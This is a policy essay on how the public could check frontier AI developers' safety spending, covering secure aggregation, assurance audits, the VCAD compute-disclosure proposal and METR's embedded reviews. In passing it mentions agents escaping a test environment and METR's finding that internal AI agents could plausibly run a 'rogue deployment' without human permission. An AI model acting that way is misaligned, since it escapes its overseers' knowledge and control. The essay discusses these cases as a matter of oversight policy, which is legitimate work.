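Boston found a way to publish totals without letting anyone see the individual figures. In 2013 the city wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay using employers' own payroll records. Employers supported the idea but worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over the data. According to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), organizations that might have held the data for them also feared lawsuits. Researchers at Boston University resolved this by offering *secure multi-party computation*, a family of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result from data that stay private.

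The method for adding up figures is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose three developers used 5, 8 and 2 million chip-hours for safety:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Random number | 412 | 967 | 138 | 1,517 |
| Masked figure (true figure plus random number) | 417 | 975 | 140 | 1,532 |

1. Each developer picks a random number and adds it to its true figure.
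2. It sends the masked figure to one organization, the server, and the random number to another, the helper.
3. The server adds up the masked figures and gets 1,532.
4. The helper adds up the random numbers, gets 1,517 and sends the server only that total.
5. The server subtracts 1,517 from 1,532 and publishes the answer, 15.

The server never receives A's random number, so it can't work out that 417 stands for 5. The helper receives 412, which has nothing to do with A's safety work. Real systems use far larger random numbers, because a masked figure of 140 would show that C's true figure is at most 140. To get a safety share for the whole group, the developers would do this twice, once for safety compute and once for all R&D compute, and the server would divide the first total by the second.

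The server and the helper could recover every figure by sharing their data with each other. In Boston, these roles belonged to the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study. Colluding would have ruined both organizations' reputations and put them at risk of lawsuits. For AI developers, the two organizations would need to be at least as independent of each other. An American and a Chinese institution might be independent enough, if developers from both countries ever agreed to take part.

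The method has worked in practice. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* reports that 114 companies with 166,705 employees took part in 2017. The 2025 study covered 101 organizations and found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, up from 79 cents two years earlier (Boston University, *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows*, 2026). Employers volunteer for the study, so some of that improvement could come from a change in which ones took part. Massachusetts has since chosen the university's system for the pay reports that employers with at least 100 workers must file by law (Boston University, *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*).

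Each employer in the Boston study also learns privately how it ranks against the others. An AI developer that ranked last could find this out in the same way but, judging by the Wisconsin hospitals, would feel less pressure to improve than if the public knew too.

The cryptography hides the companies' inputs, but the total can still reveal them. In the example, A and B can add their 5 and 8, subtract the result from 15 and find that C's figure is 2.

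Mistakes are also hard to fix. Lapets and colleagues used a version of the system for nine companies measuring their spending with local minority-owned businesses, a group not much bigger than the frontier developers. They spent a lot of time training the participants because a wrong number is often impossible to remove once it has been added to the total. One company still had trouble when it tried to enter a number above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. If one of five AI developers entered chip-hours when the form asked for thousands of chip-hours, its figure would be a thousand times too large and could dominate the total, and nobody could see who had made the mistake. Deliberately false figures would be just as hard to trace unless someone checked them before submission.

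If developers already have to file with a regulator, secure computation adds little, because an official sees the figures anyway and can correct them. It makes more sense for a voluntary pool where the developers have no official they all trust.

### Anonymous reporting about AI

California will soon test whether anonymous reporting can work for so few companies. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The first report is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the attorney general must start publishing similar summaries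 of whistleblowers' reports by the same date.

These reports will cover incidents, not safety resources, but they face the same difficulties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* explains that most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. There may therefore be very few to combine. If the office reports a total of four, readers won't know whether four developers had one each or one developer had all four. If it reports a total of zero, readers will know that every developer's figure is zero.

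Adding detail would make the report more useful, but anyone who follows the news would recognize OpenAI in an entry about agents that escaped a test environment. Removing names would mostly protect developers whose incidents had stayed out of the news, and those are the incidents the public has no other way to learn about.

Anonymity is better suited to announcing new capabilities, which is how an earlier proposal used it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (October 2024), written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about a previous California AI bill, suggested telling the public when a developer first sees a major new capability in one of its models, as defined in its own safety plan, but not how the developer achieved it. The developer could stay anonymous if the announcement came through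 the federal AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

People can prepare for a dangerous capability without knowing which company has it, so they lose little when the name is withheld. Rivals would benefit somewhat from learning that the capability is possible, and they might guess the company from its next release. The name matters much more for safety resources, because customers and recruits need to know which company has them.

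Still, an official could use this approach to report sudden changes. If the official announced that an unnamed frontier developer had cut its safety share by more than half in a year, legislators would have a reason to call all the companies to a hearing and ask each one under oath whether it had made the cut. But every developer would be under suspicion until the hearing.

### When competition law gets in the way

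Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, because companies that know each other's prices, wages or plans can stop competing without making an explicit deal. Courts in the United States judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition, rather than treating it as automatically illegal. They are more suspicious when the market has few companies and the information is recent and specific.

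Pooled figures usually raise concern when they cover prices or wages, and a yearly safety share is very different from both. But a developer with a 12% safety share that learned the average was 5% might decide it could safely cut back. Rivals would learn more about each other's plans from figures on total compute, and detailed figures on safety staff could affect how hard companies compete to hire researchers.

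For many years, companies could follow a set of numerical conditions. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or pay among health-care providers if it met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a government agency, university or trade association, ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
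- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic by weight.
- Nobody could identify a particular provider's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries relied on this *safe harbor* too. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. A Justice Department official argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors. The withdrawals didn't make such surveys illegal, but companies lost the assurance that meeting the conditions would protect them.

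The old conditions were stricter in some ways than the p% rule. The contributions of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 pass the rule easily at p = 15, but would have failed the old weight condition because two of them exceed 25% of the total. A simple average of five developers' shares would have met that condition, since each counts for 20%, but an average of four would have had too few contributors.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat properly pooled data as much less risky than individual companies' data. But they warn that even pooled data can help a small and stable group of rivals coordinate.

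Developers who pooled their figures themselves, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, would therefore need legal advice and an outside organization to handle the figures. A regulator that collected the figures under a law and published the results would largely avoid the problem, because the developers would not be making an agreement with each other.

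## Public summaries checked by outside assurers

Unlike a pooled figure, a verified summary names the developer. The underlying records stay confidential, but an independent assurer examines them on the public's behalf. As of early December 2026, no assurer appears to have published a check of any frontier developer's figure for safety compute, money or staff. The nearest test is the access Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in the second half of the year. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports had understated how fast the company's research was speeding up. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, so readers largely have to trust METR.

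### What an assurer does

Suppose a developer wants to announce that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute last quarter. The developer and the assurer first agree on criteria, in this case written definitions of safety work and R&D compute. The assurer then inspects records such as job logs, chip inventories and cloud bills. Nobody can read millions of log entries, so the assurer samples jobs and checks whether each one matches its log entry. Finally, it states a conclusion and how confident it is.

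A developer could overstate its safety share in two ways, and the assurer has to test for both. First, it might count other work as safety work, so the assurer takes jobs from the safety total and traces them back to the code and the people who ran them. Second, it might leave out some of its other research. If it used 100 units of compute for R&D, 6 of them for safety, but recorded only 75 in total, its safety share would come out at 8% instead of 6%. The assurer can't detect this from the logs alone. It has to start from something else, such as the number of chips the developer owns or rents, and check that the logs account for all of them.

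Accountants offer two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance*, the standard for an audit of a company's accounts, gives high but not absolute confidence. The assurer does enough testing to say that, in its opinion, the figure is right in all important respects. For *limited assurance*, the assurer mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistent numbers, then says only that it found no reason to think the figure is seriously wrong. A reader could easily mistake that for the stronger statement. California's climate-reporting law calls for limited assurance of companies' emissions at first and reasonable assurance from 2030, and a rule on safety shares could do the same.

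The assurer must also decide how large an error matters. An error of one percentage point is trivial in a figure of 64%, but it is a sixth of a figure of 6%. A developer can make this easier by publishing a minimum instead of an exact figure. If its best estimate is 6% and the true share could be 0.8 points higher or lower, an assurer can't vouch for exactly 6% but can vouch for "at least 5%." Rivals also learn less from a minimum.

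Cloud-computing companies already issue two kinds of assurance report, one with restricted circulation and one for the public. For a *SOC 2* report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy, using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. The report describes the company's systems, the accountants' tests and any failures they found. Companies show it mainly to customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A *SOC 3* report gives the accountants' opinion on the same kinds of controls, with the same level of assurance ("reasonable assurance"), but leaves out the tests and their results so that the company can post it on its website.

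A developer could treat its safety resources in the same way. A regulator would receive the detailed report, with the compute totals, the project breakdown and the classifications that the assurer disputed. The public version would give the safety share, the period covered, the definition used, the level of assurance and the assurer's name. OpenAI and Anthropic already get SOC 2 reports on their security, so they are familiar with the process.

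SOC reports are an imperfect model because the accountants check whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular number is right. To check a safety share, the assurer would also need the methods that auditors use on accounts. A company that gets a bad result can choose not to publish a SOC 3 report, so a rule for AI developers would have to require publication whatever the assurer concluded.

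### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed proposal of this kind in November 2026. Its *verified compute allocation disclosures* (VCAD) involve four steps:

1. **Log.** The developer records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and data, and any AI agents that the job started.
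2. **Classify.** It converts everything to hours of one reference chip and estimates how much compute sat idle. AI classifiers and human staff sort the research jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't.
3. **Publish.** It releases the division of its compute, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
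4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen's invented company shows how the categories can overlap. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, and 19% only to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers but also contributes to capabilities, because the company trains its models on the results. Serving customers therefore uses 21% in total and capabilities 66%, but adding these totals counts the 2% twice.

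The 30 project descriptions are the most direct test of a safety figure, because they could expose capabilities research a company has labeled as something else. The developer samples projects in proportion to the compute they use, so big ones appear more often. If a fraction *f* of the compute in this category is mislabeled, the chance of finding at least one mislabeled project among *n* is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, assuming readers recognize such a project when they see it.

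| Mislabeled fraction | Chance of finding one in 30 projects | Chance in 180 projects (six reports, or about a quarter of a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 84% |
| 2% | 45% | 97% |
| 5% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% |

The first report would probably expose a company that relabeled a tenth of the category, and smaller amounts would come out within a few months. In practice, the hard part is recognizing mislabeled projects, since a lot of research helps with both safety and capabilities. Rivals would also learn a good deal from the descriptions, since thirty every two weeks comes to 780 a year, and project-level detail has the best claim to trade-secret protection. A developer could reveal less to rivals by showing the descriptions only to the auditor and publishing how many the auditor thought were mislabeled.

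Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. That would be accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, where capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to about 20%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is bigger than the 4% for other research, so the method could still be too coarse to verify the share used for safety.

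Two of the evasion risks that worry them most are that a company could mislabel research or run it on chips missing from its records. They want the company to state explicitly that it does neither, in a document that carries penalties for false statements. At first this would be the safety framework that California requires, and later the company's financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be punished for lying. Executives could still lie, though, and employees could deceive the executives.

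Lifland ranks the audit above publication and says that only "VCA," without the D for disclosure, is required. Auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is divided as claimed and that there is no compute they can't see. Lifland's ranking seems right for enforcing an agreement between developers, because an auditor can report a breach to the other parties without telling the public. But Dean and Larsen also hope that a company could win the trust of competitors and the public by proving that it had slowed down, and that others would then follow. The company has to publish at least the auditor's conclusion to win the public's trust this way.

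In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed counting only published work as safety research. A company would then gain little from passing off capabilities research as safety, since all its rivals could use the results. The auditor would mainly check that the work was published and rule on exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. But researchers might avoid using the company's production code in their experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would start with a low minimum of around 5% of compute and raise it if the arrangement worked.

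### What a common standard would have to settle

An auditor can check a figure for safety resources only against a definition, and developers haven't agreed on one. A closely related problem arises with laws that apply only to models whose development took more than a certain amount of money or compute, since these laws give developers a reason to undercount. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles that would make undercounting harder.

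The first is to count everything the developer used, including failed experiments, discarded versions and other models it trained along the way. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model DeepSeek had used to teach V3. Leaving such items out of the total would make the safety share look bigger.

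Another principle would let developers exclude work that they do *only* to reduce risks to society and that doesn't make models more capable, such as filtering images of child abuse out of training data or testing for national-security risks. The developer would have to justify each exclusion in a form that an auditor can check. Casper and colleagues weren't thinking of safety shares, but a developer would be tempted to call more of its work safety work in either case, because that lowers its count under a legal threshold and raises its share under a publication rule.

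They also want separate thresholds for money and compute, because a company can trade one for the other. Human-written data costs a lot but takes almost no compute, while AI-generated data is the reverse. A developer that published safety's share of both its spending and its compute would get credit for work like reading transcripts, which takes staff but little compute. An auditor could also ask why one share rose while the other fell.

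The remaining principles are easier to apply. Developers could leave out free, openly available resources made by others. They could use reasonable estimates where exact numbers aren't available, but would have to explain them in an itemized report. Regulators would update the rules regularly as the technology changed. A new definition can suddenly change a developer's safety share, so the developer could publish one period's share under both the old and the new definition.

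Casper and colleagues admit that gray areas will remain and leave the detailed wording to future standards, so it will matter who writes them. They criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, for counting only the full training run and leaving out discarded branches, which would let developers omit much of what they used.

### Responses to VCAD

No frontier developer appears to have committed to VCAD so far. The closest thing to a reply from the head of one is Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on November 30. In it, he calls for a law requiring every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can judge its safety practices and verify that these work as described. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this but favors a cap on the share of compute that goes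 to capabilities research, whereas Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would likewise rather restrict the internal use of new models than move compute around. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean reply that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. Lifland's main argument for VCAD doesn't depend on who is right. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor must confirm that nobody is running the new model on hidden chips, which again requires an account of all the company's compute. That account would help anyone checking a safety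 share, whichever kind of slowdown developers choose.

A more basic objection is that it is too early to audit AI developers at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This is a good reason to be suspicious of an auditor who certifies a model as safe. It is less of a problem for audits of compute, since chip-hours can be counted and the main dispute is over how to classify them. But the objection also applies to treating a verified safety share as proof of safety, because an auditor could confirm how much compute a developer used for safety work even if that work was useless.

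David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying what data centers are doing can't yet support a treaty. Rival governments would need tools that work even if the other side is trying to deceive them. An auditor inside a company has an easier job, because it can interview staff, read code and hear from whistleblowers.

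### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Much of the work for the first big report was already under way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers worked for eleven weeks from August 12, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. An assurer would need the compute and headcount data, among other things, to check a safety share. But METR was investigating how much AI was speeding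 up Anthropic's research, not how much of that research was about safety.

METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

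Readers who had only those numbers might not be convinced that the pace had doubled. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the key evidence behind them. The terms gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR did so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

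The table gives readers a rough idea of what is missing, but they can't use it to check whether METR interpreted the missing material correctly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are quite uncertain how to combine it. METR also reported finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting this finding.

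*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal compute records to test this finding.

Legislators can't see the evidence either. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this "a trade-off." Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the material. A standing duty to file the unredacted version with a regulator would avoid a dispute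 over each report.

Redaction should be much less of a problem for a safety share. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, but it had published its 6% estimate a month earlier. An assurer who confirmed that estimate would reveal nothing new to rivals. METR was working inside Anthropic when the estimate came out on September 17, and had access to some of the relevant kinds of data. It doesn't appear to have published a check of the figure, but doing so would be a natural next task.

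### Comparing a public report with the private version

METR's most useful contribution so far may be its comparison of two versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a longer private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2," while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

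Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and an assurer who checked only whether each sentence was true might have approved it. METR compared the overall impressions and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, so the difference between "about two" and "less than two" mattered.

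A developer could mislead people about its safety share in the same way. If its monthly figures for a quarter were 9%, 5% and 4%, it could truthfully announce an average of 6% and not mention the decline. So the assurer should also judge whether the short public statement fairly represents the detailed report.

In May, METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. These two reviews are decent evidence that METR will publish findings its host doesn't like, though they can't show whether it left out others.

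The amount of redaction is a poor guide to how open a company has been. The team with the deepest access produced the most heavily redacted report. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was written for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report and not the data behind it, so they knew fewer secrets that the company might want to remove.

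### Assessments at several companies

METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could make one very hard to shut down.

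The companies could not veto the report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have quietly dropped out before approving the use of its private information. They could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons is a sensible way to keep four rivals in a voluntary pilot, but comparisons are one of the main reasons to publish a safety share. An assurer who depends on the companies' goodwill may be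 reluctant to report that one has a share of 2% and another 10%.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each has an agreed scope and the right to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenAI hasn't published a safety share for the assessors to check, but they could check its public 20% pledge, which runs out in mid-2027. One of the assessors could examine OpenAI's records and report whether it was on course to keep the pledge, under both the original wording and the company's later, broader interpretation. The assessor could answer yes or no for each, without revealing to rivals how many chips OpenAI had.

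### Who hires, pays and can dismiss the assurer

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. The companies give it free access to their models, which, according to Chan and Huamani, it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. This ties METR to the companies much less than a fee would, but a company could still hurt METR by withdrawing its models or its cooperation. In each case so far, the company also decided whether METR could assess it and what METR had to leave out.

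Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic has named as evaluators SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large companies. The partnership may be a small part of Accenture's revenue, but an accounting firm with a similar tie to a company would have trouble qualifying as that company's auditor.

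The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment there with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. For about half of them, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The economists changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change mattered most. All of the changes would be possible for AI developers, who could pay into a common fund.

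Illinois will make audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028, so none can drop out quietly. But requiring an audit doesn't determine who chooses the auditor, and a developer that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. The voluntary audits promised to the White House also leave that choice to each company. An annual audit would also miss changes during the year that an embedded team might notice. And because Illinois doesn't require developers to report their safety resources, auditors who compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework could check a safety share only if the developer had put one in the framework.

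*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI assurance levels" to make audits easier to compare. The levels range from an audit of a particular system over a limited time to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. They usefully add to the accountants' two levels, because a reader needs to know how hard it would have been for the company to fool the auditor as well as how confident the auditor is. An assurer might give reasonable assurance of a safety share assuming the company hasn't falsified its logs. Verifying a binding limit on capabilities research would require a level much closer to the top.

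American rules for financial audits could be a model for protecting an assurer whom the company still pays. An independent committee of the board hires the auditor, rather than the executives whose numbers are under review. A public body inspects the auditors' work. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them. A similar rule for AI developers would end the silent exits that METR allowed in its pilot.

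Financial auditors don't usually face redactions, because the law specifies what a company's accounts must contain. A law on safety shares could likewise list the few items every public summary must include, such as the share, the definition and the assurer's conclusion. Disputes over anything else could go to a state attorney general, as Hattingh proposes for safety protocols, so that the developer would no longer make the final decision on what the assurer can publish.
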